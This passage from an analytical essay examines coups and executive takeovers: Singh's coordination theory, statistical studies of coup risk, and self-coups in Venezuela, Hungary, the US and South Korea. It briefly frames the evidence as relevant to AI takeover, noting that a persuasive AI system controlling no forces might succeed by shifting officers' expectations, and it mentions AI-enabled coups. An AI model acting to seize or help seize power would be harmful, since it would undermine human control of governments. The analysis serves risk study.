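Albrecht and colleagues also don't measure rank itself. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel during both of his coups in Egypt, but they classify the one in 1952 as a combat officer coup and the one in 1954 as an elite coup, because by then he belonged to the ruling junta. At least one general took part in 49 of their combat officer coups, while 40 of their elite coups involved no generals. Their figures show that insiders have a large advantage. Connections probably explain part of that advantage, but many insiders also commanded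 a whole branch of the armed forces.

Past outcomes can also be interpreted in more than one way. Singh argues that officers who remember a successful coup expect the next one to succeed and worry less that it will end in civil war. But a country where several coups have succeeded may just have a weak government. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz adds that officers may blame earlier failures on incompetent plotters, and disregard those failures when somebody they respect makes a new attempt.

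### Seven attempts in Ghana

Most of Singh's book consists of case studies, because statistics on outcomes cannot show what officers believed at the time. Seven of the eight are from Ghana between 1967 and 1981: two coups from the top, two from the middle and three from the bottom. Singh interviewed participants for around six hours each, as well as people who knew them.

In 1967 junior officers tried to overthrow Ghana's National Liberation Council, the junta that had taken power the year before. Singh argues that they came close because they controlled what the rest of the army heard, and the resulting confusion discouraged senior officers from resisting. The attempt ended when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz thinks the case counts against Singh's theory, since loyalty prevailed over the plotters' control of information. The case better supports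 a weaker claim, that confusion can let a small group get close to taking power before anyone resists.

In May 1979, Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings led a failed mutiny in Ghana, and the government put him on trial. On June 4, less than three weeks after the mutiny, soldiers freed him and overthrew the government of General Fred Akuffo. The balance of weapons cannot have changed much in that time, so it does not explain why the mutiny failed and the coup succeeded.

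Soldiers' expectations may have changed, but so had their opinions, because the trial had made Rawlings a hero in the barracks. The CIA's *Haiti*, a declassified paper on junior officers, compares the coups in Ghana and Liberia and favors an explanation closer to the election account. According to the paper, both governments had lost their legitimacy, and a small event was enough to bring them down. The CIA's explanation and Singh's fit equally well with soldiers who are angry at their generals and have just learned that their comrades are angry too.

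### Spain, 1981

On February 23, 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 members of the Civil Guard, Spain's militarized police, into the lower house of parliament and took the deputies and the cabinet hostage. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. Most other regional commanders did not commit themselves at first. King Juan Carlos spent the evening telephoning them, and shortly after one in the morning he appeared on television in military uniform to oppose the coup. Milans del Bosch gave up before dawn, and Tejero surrendered around midday.

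The rest of the army never fought the plotters, and for several hours nobody could be sure that it would. An advocate of the battle account could still say that the plotters lost because they had far fewer troops, but the balance of force would have looked very different if several more regions had joined Milans del Bosch. We therefore need to explain why they did not.

Popular support explains little about that night. The mass marches for democracy, which drew more than a million people in Madrid, took place on February 27, after the coup was over. Commanders may still have expected the public to reject a junta, which would have made joining the coup less attractive.

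Singh told On the Media that the king's broadcast defeated the coup. Each commander could be confident that all the others had heard the king, so he could expect them to stay loyal. The telephone calls could not have given commanders the same confidence, because in each call a single commander learned what the king wanted but remained unsure what his colleagues knew.

However, the king was also the commander in chief, and he was the chosen successor of Francisco Franco, whom many of these officers had served and admired. Some of them may have obeyed because they thought they owed him obedience, whatever they expected their colleagues to do. If so, the king's calls may have decided the outcome before he went on television. The officers' beliefs explain the coup's failure better than force or popular support does, but those beliefs depended on the army already accepting the king's authority.

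Orbach makes a similar point about Japan in February 1936, when junior officers leading more than a thousand soldiers killed several political and military leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. In the first hours, generals who sympathized with the rebels were in a better position than those who did not, and some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to suppress the rebellion and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it. Even the rebels believed his authority was divine, so their support collapsed. Orbach concludes that ideology matters more than Singh allows.

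Singh's theory is consistent with officers obeying the emperor, because an officer who expects everyone else to obey the emperor has a good reason to obey him too. But the theory does not explain why everyone expected others to obey Hirohito and not the minister of war. To explain that, we need to know what Japanese officers believed about their emperor.

### The Soviet Union, 1991

The failed coup of August 1991 is a harder test, because almost everything except expectations favored the plotters. The committee that detained Mikhail Gorbachev included the defense minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, and it had tanks in Moscow. Its main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, was president of the Russian republic and had a parliament building, a crowd of supporters and very few soldiers. Singh's theory also gave reason to expect success, since officers usually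 believe that a coup from the top will succeed.

The committee planned to storm the parliament but called off the attack at the last moment. In Orbach's summary of Singh's account, Yeltsin's side had waged a misinformation campaign that portrayed the committee as decrepit old men whose troops were deserting in large numbers. The committee's members became almost certain that their soldiers would not obey an order to attack. The coup collapsed soon afterward.

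The battle account explains this case poorly, because the side with far more force gave up without using most of it. The popular support account is harder to dismiss, because tens of thousands of people stood around the parliament and storming it would have meant killing many of them. A soldier could refuse to do that without predicting what other soldiers would do.

The crowd and the rumors probably reinforced each other. A crowd makes an attack bloodier, which gives each unit more reason to refuse and to expect that the others will refuse. Because the committee never gave the final order, we cannot know whether its troops would have obeyed. If they would have, a false belief saved Yeltsin; otherwise, the committee was right about its weakness and the misinformation only reinforced a correct belief. The case shows that control of the ministries and the tanks is not enough, but it does not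 prove that the plotters would have won if they had been more confident.

### Beliefs and real strength

The most serious objection to Singh is that officers' beliefs may result from facts that would have decided the coup anyway. Rabinowitz suggests that an army may find plotters convincing because the government has already lost its legitimacy, or unconvincing because it is popular.

The ten-battalion example has two possible outcomes because every commander knows how many battalions the coup needs. In the model by Baker and colleagues from the previous section, each person instead has a slightly different estimate of the regime's strength and cannot be sure what the others think. Each level of regime strength then leads to only one outcome. With B = 4 and C = 10, the coup succeeds if it needs less than B / (B + C), or 29 percent, of the people who might join. Plotters who needed two of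 the eight undecided battalions would succeed, but plotters who needed five would fail, because a commander who has more to lose than to gain and is unsure of his colleagues takes the safer side.

In that model, beliefs still cause the outcome, but strength largely determines the beliefs. A public announcement can weaken the link between strength and beliefs, because it gives everyone the same information at once, which makes it easier to guess what others will do. The theory that beliefs can outweigh strength is therefore most plausible where officers share a source of news but know little directly about each other's plans. How often that happens matters for AI takeover, because a very persuasive system that controlled no forces would have a much better chance if officers' expectations could change independently of real strength.

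Singh's best reply is that neither strength nor popularity predicts outcomes well by itself. For example, the Soviet committee had overwhelming force and lost. But one case does not show how often force decides coups, and nobody has a good measure of each side's strength in most of the 471 cases.

### Reconstructing what officers thought

Another objection is that much of the evidence about beliefs comes from interviews conducted years later. An officer who joined the winners has a motive to say that he wanted to prevent bloodshed, even if he didn't. Some plotters convinced Singh that they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic, but he later learned that they had begun to consider a coup years earlier, in very different circumstances. He told Democracy Paradox that he could not determine officers' motives even from six-hour interviews checked against the accounts of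 people who knew them.

He can answer that testing his theory requires knowing only which side an officer expected to win, which is easier to establish than why somebody wanted a coup. Soldiers' behavior offers the theory some independent support, since most coups involve little fighting and losing factions tend to surrender. But troops who correctly judged that they were outgunned would also surrender, so this evidence does not show whether expectations or military strength decided the outcome.

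The theory also risks explaining any result after the fact. Hugo Chávez's 1992 coup attempt in Venezuela had widespread support, and Singh attributes its failure to a garbled message. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over television stations and still lost. Singh told On the Media that their statement lacked credibility, partly because nobody knew who was behind it. Both explanations are plausible, but if we judge whether a broadcast was convincing by whether the coup succeeded, no coup could disprove the theory. Orbach concludes instead from Turkey that plotters in a modern country can no longer silence the other side.

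The choice of cases also limits the theory. Orbach notes that the data begin in 1950 and leave out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan, and that conclusions drawn mainly from Ghana may not apply elsewhere. Anderson argues that a country used to bloodless coups needs a different analysis from one like Chile in 1973, where a coup was a complete break with the past. Unlike officers who are used to coups, those in a country like Chile have almost no experience to guide their guesses about each other, and strong convictions may matter more. Sutton points out that the theory requires both factions to care more about avoiding bloodshed than about winning. In Spain in 1936, enough officers on each side cared more about winning that the coup led to a civil war lasting almost three years.

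Several critics also think Singh gives civilians too small a part. Zunes (2016) complains that most research on coups ignores civil society and nonviolent resistance. Böhmelt, Pilster and Tago, in *Naval Forces and Civil-Military Relations*, accept the coordination model but think Singh goes too far in discounting public opinion. They quote Golbery do Couto e Silva, a Brazilian general involved in several coup attempts in the 1960s, who said that activists for or against a government are always a minority of officers, and that the rest are strict legalists or simply not activists. He said the activists wait until a consensus has formed because they do not want to risk bloodshed or a split in the army. His description of the army is close to Singh's, but he thought a movement to overthrow a president also needs public opinion to help convince the military.

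## Which conditions go with attempts and with success

Singh's theory is about what happens once a coup has begun. Most statistical researchers study why officers attempt coups in some countries and not in others. People often merge the two questions because the number of governments that fall to coups equals the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Suppose officers make two attempts per century in a rich country and four in a poor one, and half succeed in each. The poor country loses twice as many governments, even though a coup there is no more likely to succeed once it has begun.

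A condition can affect the number of coup attempts without affecting their success rate if it changes how much soldiers want a new government but not their chance of installing one, as low pay may do. Conditions that change the chance of success are harder to trace, because plotters who notice them wait for a better chance. A new presidential guard may therefore lower the success rate only if officers underestimate it.

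### Sixty-six proposed causes

Researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups, and most studies test a few, each against a different set of alternatives. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, tested 66 of the proposed causes together, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They studied whether a coup was attempted, not whether it succeeded.

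A regression estimates how strongly one factor goes with coup attempts while holding some other factors fixed. The estimate depends on which other factors are included, so a researcher with a favorite theory can find a combination that supports it. Extreme bounds analysis guards against this by running a very large number of combinations. Gassebner and colleagues put seven common variables in every regression: income per person, economic growth, democracy, whether the country had already had a coup, and three terms for the time since the last one. They tested each of the other 59 factors with every possible set of up to three of the rest, which meant about 32,500 regressions per factor. A second version, which compared each country only with itself at other times, brought the total to over three million.

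They called a factor robust if more than 90 percent of the distribution of its estimates lay on one side of zero. A factor with no relation to coups would score around 50 percent. These are some of the scores from the first version:

| Factor | Score | Attempts are |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier coup in the country | 99.7% | more likely |
| Government crises | 99.1% | more likely |
| Slow economic growth | 95.6% | more likely |
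| Purges | 93.5% | more likely |
| Repression | 93.3% | more likely |
| General strikes | 93.1% | more likely |
| Secure property rights | 91.5% | less likely |
| Democratic neighbors | 90.1% | less likely |
| Recent coups in the region | 70.6% | not robust |
| Income per person | 70.4% | not robust |
| Democracy | 61.6% | not robust |
| Number of separate military organizations | 50.6% | not robust |

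Income is the most surprising failure, since 33 of the 42 earlier studies reviewed had included it. Inequality, ethnic divisions, oil, and the size and budget of the army also failed. Civil war passed only in the second version. Growth has a fairly large effect. Attempts occur in only about 4 percent of country-years, and the average estimate implies that growth ten percentage points lower raises the chance of an attempt by about 0.15 percentage points each month, or 1.8 points over a year.

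Gassebner and colleagues warn that their test is severe and that a factor which fails it may still matter. Income could be one such factor, because every regression holds past coups fixed. If poverty causes a country's first coup and that coup leads to others, much of poverty's effect will be counted as an effect of past coups. Some of the robust factors may be symptoms of a coup threat rather than causes of coups. A ruler who suspects a plot is likely to purge officers and repress opponents, and the coup may then happen anyway.

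### The coup trap

*Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) is the best-known account of poverty and coups. It covers 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 and finds that poor countries were more likely to lose a government to a coup, and that one coup made further coups more likely. A poor country that has its first coup can therefore get stuck in a series of them. The Globalist cites a "classic study" of this trap in which each doubling of income cut the probability of a successful coup by 40 to 70 percent, depending on the region.

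Londregan and Poole found little evidence that coups keep these countries poor by slowing income growth. However, Gassebner and colleagues cite later research that found that successful coups against democracies do slow growth.

Londregan and Poole's main analysis also left out failed coups, as Powell points out in *Coups and Conflict* (2012). It therefore cannot distinguish a country where officers attempt coups more often from one where their attempts succeed more often. This may partly explain why income looked important in their study but unimportant in the one by Gassebner and colleagues, which counted every attempt.

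The evidence about past coups is stronger. Powell estimates that a country which had a coup attempt last year has a 38 percent chance of another this year. The chance falls to 17 percent after five years without an attempt and about 5 percent after ten. The earlier coup sets an example, its causes may persist, and sometimes the participants are the same. The elite army unit that helped bring Andry Rajoelina to power in Madagascar in 2009 turned against him in October 2025, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem Isn't Restricted to the Sahel Region*.

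### Pay, equipment and rival forces

Powell's study, which covers 151 countries from 1961 to 2008, is unusual because it estimates attempts and outcomes separately, using the kind of two-equation model described earlier. The table compares countries at the 20th and 80th percentiles of each factor, except in the last row, which compares civilian with military governments.

| Change | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
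|---|---|---|
| More military spending per soldier | falls from 3.3% to 1.9% | also falls |
| More armored vehicles per soldier | falls by 31% | no clear change |
| More counterbalancing | no clear change | falls from 69% to 36% |
| Military instead of civilian government | rises from 2.7% to 5.5% | no clear change |

Powell found that better-equipped soldiers attempt coups less often and are no more likely to succeed when they do.

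Income had no clear effect on attempts in this model, but it did when Powell removed spending per soldier from the model. A country at the 20th percentile of income then had a 3.5 percent chance of an attempt in a year, compared with 2.2 percent at the 80th. Powell concludes that wealth matters because it lets governments pay for their soldiers' loyalty. If that is right, wealth protects governments only while their safety depends on people whom money can satisfy.

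The counterbalancing result fits poorly with Capozza's argument that a government's strength does not affect the success rate. Plotters facing rival forces should have waited until their odds were as good as anyone else's, if they judged those forces correctly. Instead, they seem to have gone ahead and lost, perhaps because nobody could tell beforehand which side a presidential guard would take. But the estimate comes from only 83 attempts and is 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

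The finding that counterbalancing does not deter attempts is also doubtful. Rulers build rival forces when they fear a coup, so the governments that counterbalance most may be those that would otherwise have faced the most attempts. Powell's journal article *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), which used data up to 2000, described both army spending and counterbalancing as effective deterrents.

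### Juntas, strongmen and parties

Military regimes face more coup attempts than personalist regimes, and personalist regimes face more than dominant-party regimes, but coups succeed at similar rates in all three. Regime type therefore seems to matter mainly for how often coups are attempted.

The usual explanation is that regimes differ in who can replace the leader and how. The members of a junta command troops and often have no agreed way to choose a successor, so a dispute among them can quickly become a coup. In a personalist regime, one ruler controls appointments and can purge rivals, but nobody knows who should take over if he weakens or dies. A ruling party offers ambitious people careers that will outlast the current leader, and a way to replace him without soldiers. Powell cites research finding that single-party states are among the most stable regimes, more stable even than multiparty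 democracies.

Powell also found that attempts are much less likely in firm democracies and firm dictatorships than in regimes in between. The chance of an attempt was 5.8 percent a year in the most mixed regimes and 1.1 percent at either extreme. This helps explain why democracy failed the test by Gassebner and colleagues. Their yes-or-no measure groups Sweden with a democracy that held its first election last year, and a secure one-party state with a collapsing junta.

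### Do coups spread?

In *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018) found that protests and other mass movements spread between countries, but found no good evidence that coups do. They used extreme bounds analysis with nearly 1.2 million models. Coups often come in clusters, and commentators tend to call them contagious, but neighboring countries may have coups at about the same time because they share a war or an economic crisis. Earlier studies could not separate this from imitation.

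The political scientists Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell argue in allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* that statistical studies may miss imitation because they usually look for it only within one to three years. Gamal Abdel Nasser's Free Officers overthrew the Egyptian monarchy in 1952, but the first successful coup modeled on theirs, in Iraq, came in 1958, after Nasser had become a hero across the region. Rulers also learn from coups abroad. Jordan and Saudi Arabia uncovered and stopped similar plots. If a coup both encourages plotters and alarms governments, its net effect on later coups could be close to zero.

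This is plausible, but an effect that may take six years to appear is very hard to distinguish from coincidence. Also, the Free Officers are a famous case because other officers copied them, so a fair test would have to include the coups that nobody copied.

Ben Hammou and Powell count 11 successful and five failed coups in Africa from 2020 to December 2025, a success rate of 69 percent. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) notes that two of the successes, in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, and the failure in Benin came within eight weeks. If the true success rate were still one half, 11 or more successes in 16 attempts would happen about one time in ten, so these results are weak evidence that coups have become easier.

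Several of these coups were popular. In *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, Yekple and Mitkov (2026) argue that people want generals to remove bad leaders and then return to their barracks, which the generals often fail to do. In allAfrica's *Coups in Africa*, Ernest Harsch examines five countries where soldiers overthrew elected governments. In Mali, Guinea and Gabon, many people thought the leaders had rigged elections or broken term limits. In Burkina Faso and Niger, the juntas mainly blamed the governments for losing ground to jihadist insurgents.

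Harsch chose only countries where a coup succeeded, so his cases cannot show how often bad government leads to one. Senegal's president also tried to prolong his rule, but mass protests in 2023 and 2024 forced an election instead. Public approval is also not enough for a coup to succeed. In Benin, support for army rule rose from under 11 percent in 2013 to about a third of the population, yet the government regained full control within a day of a coup attempt. The United Nations' development agency (UNDP 2026) examines Benin, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau by separating long-standing conditions from recent political changes and immediate triggers.

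### Are rich, old democracies safe?

Many of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are in the United States, which is a rich and very old democracy. If such countries are safe from coups, the record from Bolivia or Ghana may tell us little about them. The argument for their safety has four premises:

1. Since 1945, almost no rich, long-lived democracy has lost its government to a coup.
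2. Wealth and long experience of democracy are the reason.
3. They will still protect these countries once advanced AI is available.
4. A coup is the kind of seizure we should worry about.

The first premise is close to true. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Three cases show how much the premise's truth depends on what counts as "rich" and "long-lived".

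Argentina was one of the ten or so richest countries in the world before the First World War. In 1916 it elected a president by secret ballot and universal male suffrage for the first time. Despite the country's wealth, the army overthrew the elected government in 1930, when the democracy was only 14 years old. Five more coups followed by 1976. The main datasets start too late to include the 1930 coup.

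Chile, by contrast, was much poorer than the United States or Western Europe. Elected presidents had governed it since 1932, but the military still seized power in September 1973. By then Chile had most of the conditions that Gassebner and colleagues found to be robust: a shrinking economy, strikes, a government in crisis, and a failed revolt by a tank regiment that June.

France in 1958 is the hardest case. It was prosperous and had been a democracy since the 1870s, apart from the years of German occupation. In May, officers and settlers in Algiers seized the government's headquarters there and demanded the return of Charles de Gaulle. Paratroopers from Algeria took Corsica, and the army prepared to land near Paris. The prime minister resigned, and on June 1 parliament voted de Gaulle into office. The army had used the threat of force to replace the government of a rich democracy, though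 one can say that no coup succeeded, because the vote was legal.

A defender of the first premise can exclude Argentina because its democracy was too young, Chile because it was too poor, and France because its change of power was too lawful. Each exclusion is reasonable, but after enough of them the premise covers only countries that have never had a coup and no longer predicts much.

One objection to the second premise is that the reassuring cases are few and not independent. If something has never happened in n independent trials, the highest plausible rate is about 3/n, since a higher rate would almost certainly have produced at least one case. Suppose that 20 rich, old democracies have each gone 75 years without a successful coup. Treating those 1,500 country-years as independent would put each country's risk below about 0.2 percent a year. But most of these countries were allied with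 the United States, had decades of rising incomes, and faced the Soviet Union as a rival. If these shared conditions kept them all safe, we have only 75 years of evidence about one group, and the limit rises to 4 percent a year. Over a decade, this raises the highest plausible chance of a coup from 2 percent to 34 percent.

The second figure is too pessimistic. These countries had separate armies and went through different scandals, lost wars and recessions, and their armies never attempted a coup. A military coup in any one of them next year is therefore very unlikely. This record is much weaker evidence about a future in which the conditions these countries shared have changed.

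It is also unclear whether wealth and democracy protected countries from coups, since Gassebner and colleagues found neither to be a robust predictor. But their models cannot show whether they did, because they add the same risk for a recession in Norway as in Niger. No rich democracy had a coup attempt during the recession of 2008 and 2009, which suggests that a crisis is dangerous mainly where the government is already weak.

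The third premise is the least certain. If Powell is right that wealth protects a government by keeping soldiers content, that protection will weaken as machines take over the soldiers' work. Advanced AI could also cause economic and political disruption worse than anything these countries have faced since 1945, so the record has no examples of how they cope with disruption that severe.

The fourth premise is false if the danger comes from the person already in charge. An elected leader who dismantles the checks on their power can end a democracy without a coup.

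## How leaders already in office take over

Powell and Thyne excluded 52 self-coups from their data because self-coups fall outside the definition of a coup. That is sensible in a study of coups, but it makes the resulting success rate of about one half a poor guide to how hard it is to take over a state. Everyone in the coup data had to overcome a sitting leader, whereas a president who closes the legislature already holds the office that coup plotters fail to reach about half the time.

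The count of 52 self-coups is incomplete because it includes only those already in earlier lists of coups. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight datasets with new research and found 147 between 1950 and 2022. Another 90 candidates did not fully meet the criteria, which require a rapid and illegitimate move by the leader. Other researchers have found that about 80 percent of similar events succeed. If the same were true of the 147, adding them to roughly 500 coup attempts, half of them successful, would raise the overall success rate from 50 to 57 percent. That combined rate would be too high for attempts to overthrow a leader and much too low for self-coups.

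### Five ways of counting

Zhu's 2024 thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counts 83 attempts by leaders between 1945 and 2023 to stay in office beyond the limit that applied when they arrived. In 64 of these attempts, or 77 percent, the leader stayed on.

Leaders who changed the rules to allow themselves another term succeeded in 26 of 37 cases. All ten who abolished term limits succeeded, as did all five who delayed an election, but all three who refused to accept an election result failed. Part of this pattern may come from how researchers label cases. If a leader tries to abolish term limits and fails, the limits remain, and a researcher may record the attempt under another heading or miss it. Zhu describes Sukarno's 1963 bid to become Indonesia's president for life as a failure, yet also lists seven such bids, all successful.

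John Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who work on the Colpus coup dataset, count only illegal acts by democratically elected leaders as self-coups. In Asia Times, they listed 46 self-coups since 1945 and reported that more than four out of five succeeded, but they didn't define success. They leave out Bolivia's president Evo Morales, who got past a term limit in 2017 with the courts' approval. Zhu's definition also covers legal term extensions.

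*The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) reports that dictators succeeded in 18 of 21 self-coup attempts, but leaders of democracies succeeded in only four of nine. It counts an attempt when a chief executive coerces or threatens another branch of government, and a success when the leader holds on to power by making that branch powerless or disrupting its work.

If the true rate for elected leaders were 80 percent, four or fewer successes in nine attempts would happen about one time in fifty, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The definitions are a better explanation, because Chin and Wright's includes attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections, which are more common in their data than declarations of emergency. Elected leaders seem to succeed much less often at self-coups that everyone recognizes immediately.

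Gradual takeovers are harder to count. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, list 495 events involving 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. They include an event only if it significantly reduced the limits on the leader's power. This excludes most failed attempts, so the data cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, track countries instead of leaders. Their project, V-Dem, asks thousands of experts to rate political institutions and turns the answers into scores between 0 and 1. A country is "autocratizing" if small yearly declines in its electoral democracy score add up to more than 0.1. At the end of 2025, 44 countries were autocratizing, and 28 of them had been democracies when the decline began. Fifteen of the 28 had become autocracies.

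| Study | Who or what it counts | What success means | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Leaders trying to outstay their term | The leader stays on | 64 of 83 (77%) |
| Chin and Wright | Illegal power grabs by elected leaders | No definition given | Over 80% of 46 |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Coercion of another branch, in democracies | The leader keeps power and the branch cannot do its work | 4 of 9 (44%) |
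| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | The same, in dictatorships | The same | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | Events that reduce limits on a leader | Built into the definition | None |
| Nord and colleagues | Democracies in decline in 2025 | The country becomes an autocracy | 15 of 28 (54%) |

The 54 percent is hard to interpret. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only in the last two reports, and without them the figure would be 15 of 20, or 75 percent. But the list covers only declines still under way, so it has dropped countries that stopped their decline, as well as Russia and Türkiye, which had settled into stable autocracy.

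### Does a high success rate mean the job is easy?

A plotter should act when the chance of success is above C / (B + C), where B is the gain from success and C the loss from failure. A president already has most of what a coup plotter hopes to gain, so B is fairly small. C is large, because a failed self-coup usually costs the president the office. Chin and Wright found only one leader who stayed in office for more than a year after failing, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, and he had to agree to new elections in which he would not run.

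Presidents who would lose four times as much from a failed takeover as they would gain from a successful one need at least an 80 percent chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile. In Capozza's model, plotters strike as soon as they reach their threshold, so these presidents would succeed 80 percent of the time. They could succeed more often than colonels just because they are more careful.

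The number of successes is better evidence that incumbents have an easier task. Baturo and Tolstrup's data include 279 leaders, while plotters have carried out about 250 successful coups since 1950. The periods differ, and a leader who reduces the limits on their power often gains less than a plotter who takes over a government. Even so, if good opportunities were as rare for presidents as they are for colonels, careful presidents would seldom act, and this many takeovers would be hard to explain.

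### Why opponents do not act

The police, the treasury and the army already take orders from the president's office, so a president who takes more power, for example by dismissing a court, mostly needs officers to carry on as before. A colonel attempting a coup has to get other officers to do something unusual. Commanders who wait to see what their colleagues do therefore hurt the colonel but help the president, whose opponents have to coordinate to stop him. A head of state who attempted an AI-enabled coup would begin with this advantage.

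Executive aggrandizement makes coordination harder still, because its methods also have innocent uses. Pion-Berlin and colleagues, summarizing Nancy Bermeo's account, describe several such methods. The leader's own party can pass laws that give the executive more authority. The leader can also use a crisis to justify emergency decrees, or a referendum to create an assembly that rewrites the constitution.

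The formula for plotters also applies to people who might resist. As an invented example, suppose a senior judge values the whole system of checks at 10 and would lose something worth 2, perhaps her career, if she resisted and failed. If the president tries to abolish every check in one night, she should resist if her chance of success is above 2/12, or 17 percent. If the president instead removes the checks in ten steps worth 1 each, she should resist any single step only if her chance of success is above 2/3, or 67 percent.

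She would prevent the other nine steps by stopping the first, but only if the president is planning them. If she thinks there is a 20 percent chance of this, stopping the first step is worth 1 + 0.2 × 9, or 2.8, and her threshold is 2/4.8, or 42 percent. A plausible excuse therefore helps the president even when most people only half believe it.

By the time the pattern is obvious, resistance may be less likely to work, because the president's appointees decide the court cases and run the television stations. Carolina Plescia, a political scientist quoted in Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026*, stresses early action because reversal becomes much harder once institutions are damaged. But the evidence of a takeover is also weakest early on.

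### Venezuela

Venezuela's record of 13 failed coup attempts and no successes leaves out January 1958, when a military revolt and a general strike drove out the dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez. In February 1992, Hugo Chávez, then a lieutenant colonel, led one of the failed attempts. He spent two years in prison, received a pardon, and won the presidency in December 1998 with 56 percent of the vote.

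Chávez wanted an assembly to write a new constitution. The existing constitution did not provide for one, but the Supreme Court let him hold a referendum on the idea, and voters approved. In July 1999 his supporters won more than 90 percent of the assembly's seats, far above their share of the vote. The assembly declared an emergency in the judiciary and gave itself the power to dismiss judges. A divided Supreme Court accepted this, and its president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned in protest. By the end of the year Venezuela had a new constitution that lengthened the presidential term, allowed immediate re-election and abolished the senate.

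In April 2002 military officers removed Chávez for about two days. After the businessman they installed, Pedro Carmona, dissolved the legislature and the Supreme Court, much of the army turned against him, and loyal soldiers brought Chávez back. The coup counts as a failure under the seven-day rule, and it gave Chávez a reason to purge the officer corps.

Two years later Chávez's majority in the legislature enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and chose the new judges. The opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative election, which left the government's allies with every seat. In December 2007 Chávez narrowly lost a referendum that would have abolished presidential term limits. He held a second referendum 14 months later and won. The first defeat did him little harm, whereas a colonel whose coup narrowly fails can expect prison.

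His successor, Nicolás Maduro, benefited from these changes. When the opposition won two thirds of the legislature in December 2015, the Supreme Court blocked its laws, and in 2017 the court briefly claimed the legislature's powers. Nord and colleagues place Venezuela among the world's least democratic countries in 2025.

The coups and the takeover happened in the same country, so many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries don't apply. But Chávez was also popular, won several elections, and governed during an oil boom, and a less popular president might have failed. His popularity also makes it hard to say when the takeover began. In 1999 many Venezuelans saw, with some reason, a majority replacing a discredited political order. Baturo and Tolstrup use Chávez as an example of a long takeover that moves a country from one type of regime to another.

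### Hungary and the way back

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote in Hungary and two thirds of the seats. That was enough to change the constitution in Hungary's single-chamber parliament, without a special assembly. Fidesz wrote a new constitution, enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, and lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them. The European Union's highest court ruled against the lower age in 2012, but most of those judges never returned to their posts. Under a new electoral law, Fidesz won two thirds of the seats again in 2014 with 45 percent of the vote.

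Nord and colleagues report that Hungary's score for liberal democracy, which covers courts and civil liberties as well as elections, fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025. This was the largest fall among the 24 countries whose decline followed a period of stability. They classify Hungary in 2025 as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it holds multiparty elections but they are not sufficiently free and fair.

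Hungary continued to hold elections that opposition parties could enter, which most juntas do not allow. But voting out a party like Fidesz does not undo what it has done. Its appointees may have years left in their posts, and many Hungarian laws require a two-thirds majority to change. A successor would have to govern with those appointees and laws in place unless it won two thirds of the seats, in which case it could rewrite the rules as easily as Fidesz did.

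Poland's Law and Justice party had filled courts and public media with its allies before it lost its majority in October 2023. The new government quickly took back public broadcasting, but reforming the courts was harder because a president from the old ruling camp could veto its reforms, and it lacked the votes to override him. Nord and colleagues still count Poland among ten countries that are recovering from an earlier decline in democracy.

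Zhu also finds that takeovers by incumbents do more lasting harm than coups. On average, a country's democracy score falls sharply after a coup but recovers within two years, whereas it is still down two years after a leader overstays their term. This may be partly because many coups remove dictators, under whom there was little democracy to lose. Trying to hold power for life by overstaying is also risky. An earlier draft by Zhu cites research on non-democratic countries in which about 62 percent of leaders who overstayed eventually lost office by force or assassination.

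The United States is the country on V-Dem's list that matters most for AI. Nord and colleagues estimate that its liberal democracy score has fallen by 0.22 since 2023, mostly during 2025, and call this the fastest executive aggrandizement in modern history. They find only six larger one-year falls worldwide since 2000, five after military coups and one after a self-coup in Tunisia. Their scores for American elections have remained stable, and expert ratings of a single contentious year could turn out too harsh. But if the scores are even roughly right, wealth and a long democratic history protect a country much better against military coups than against a president who expands their own power.

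### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea tried to take over in one night rather than over years, as Orbán had. The opposition had controlled the National Assembly throughout Yoon's presidency and had won it again by a landslide in April 2024. According to GIGA (2025), he was also under pressure from investigations of his wife, and conspiracy theories about election fraud helped trigger the crisis.

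| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27 pm, December 3 | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 11:00 pm | A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's, and puts the media under army control |
| Shortly before midnight | Helicopters begin landing special forces at the Assembly |
| About 12:30 am | Soldiers break windows to get in, and staff barricade the corridors |
| 1:02 am | All 190 members present vote to end martial law |
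| About 4:30 am | Yoon announces that he will lift it |

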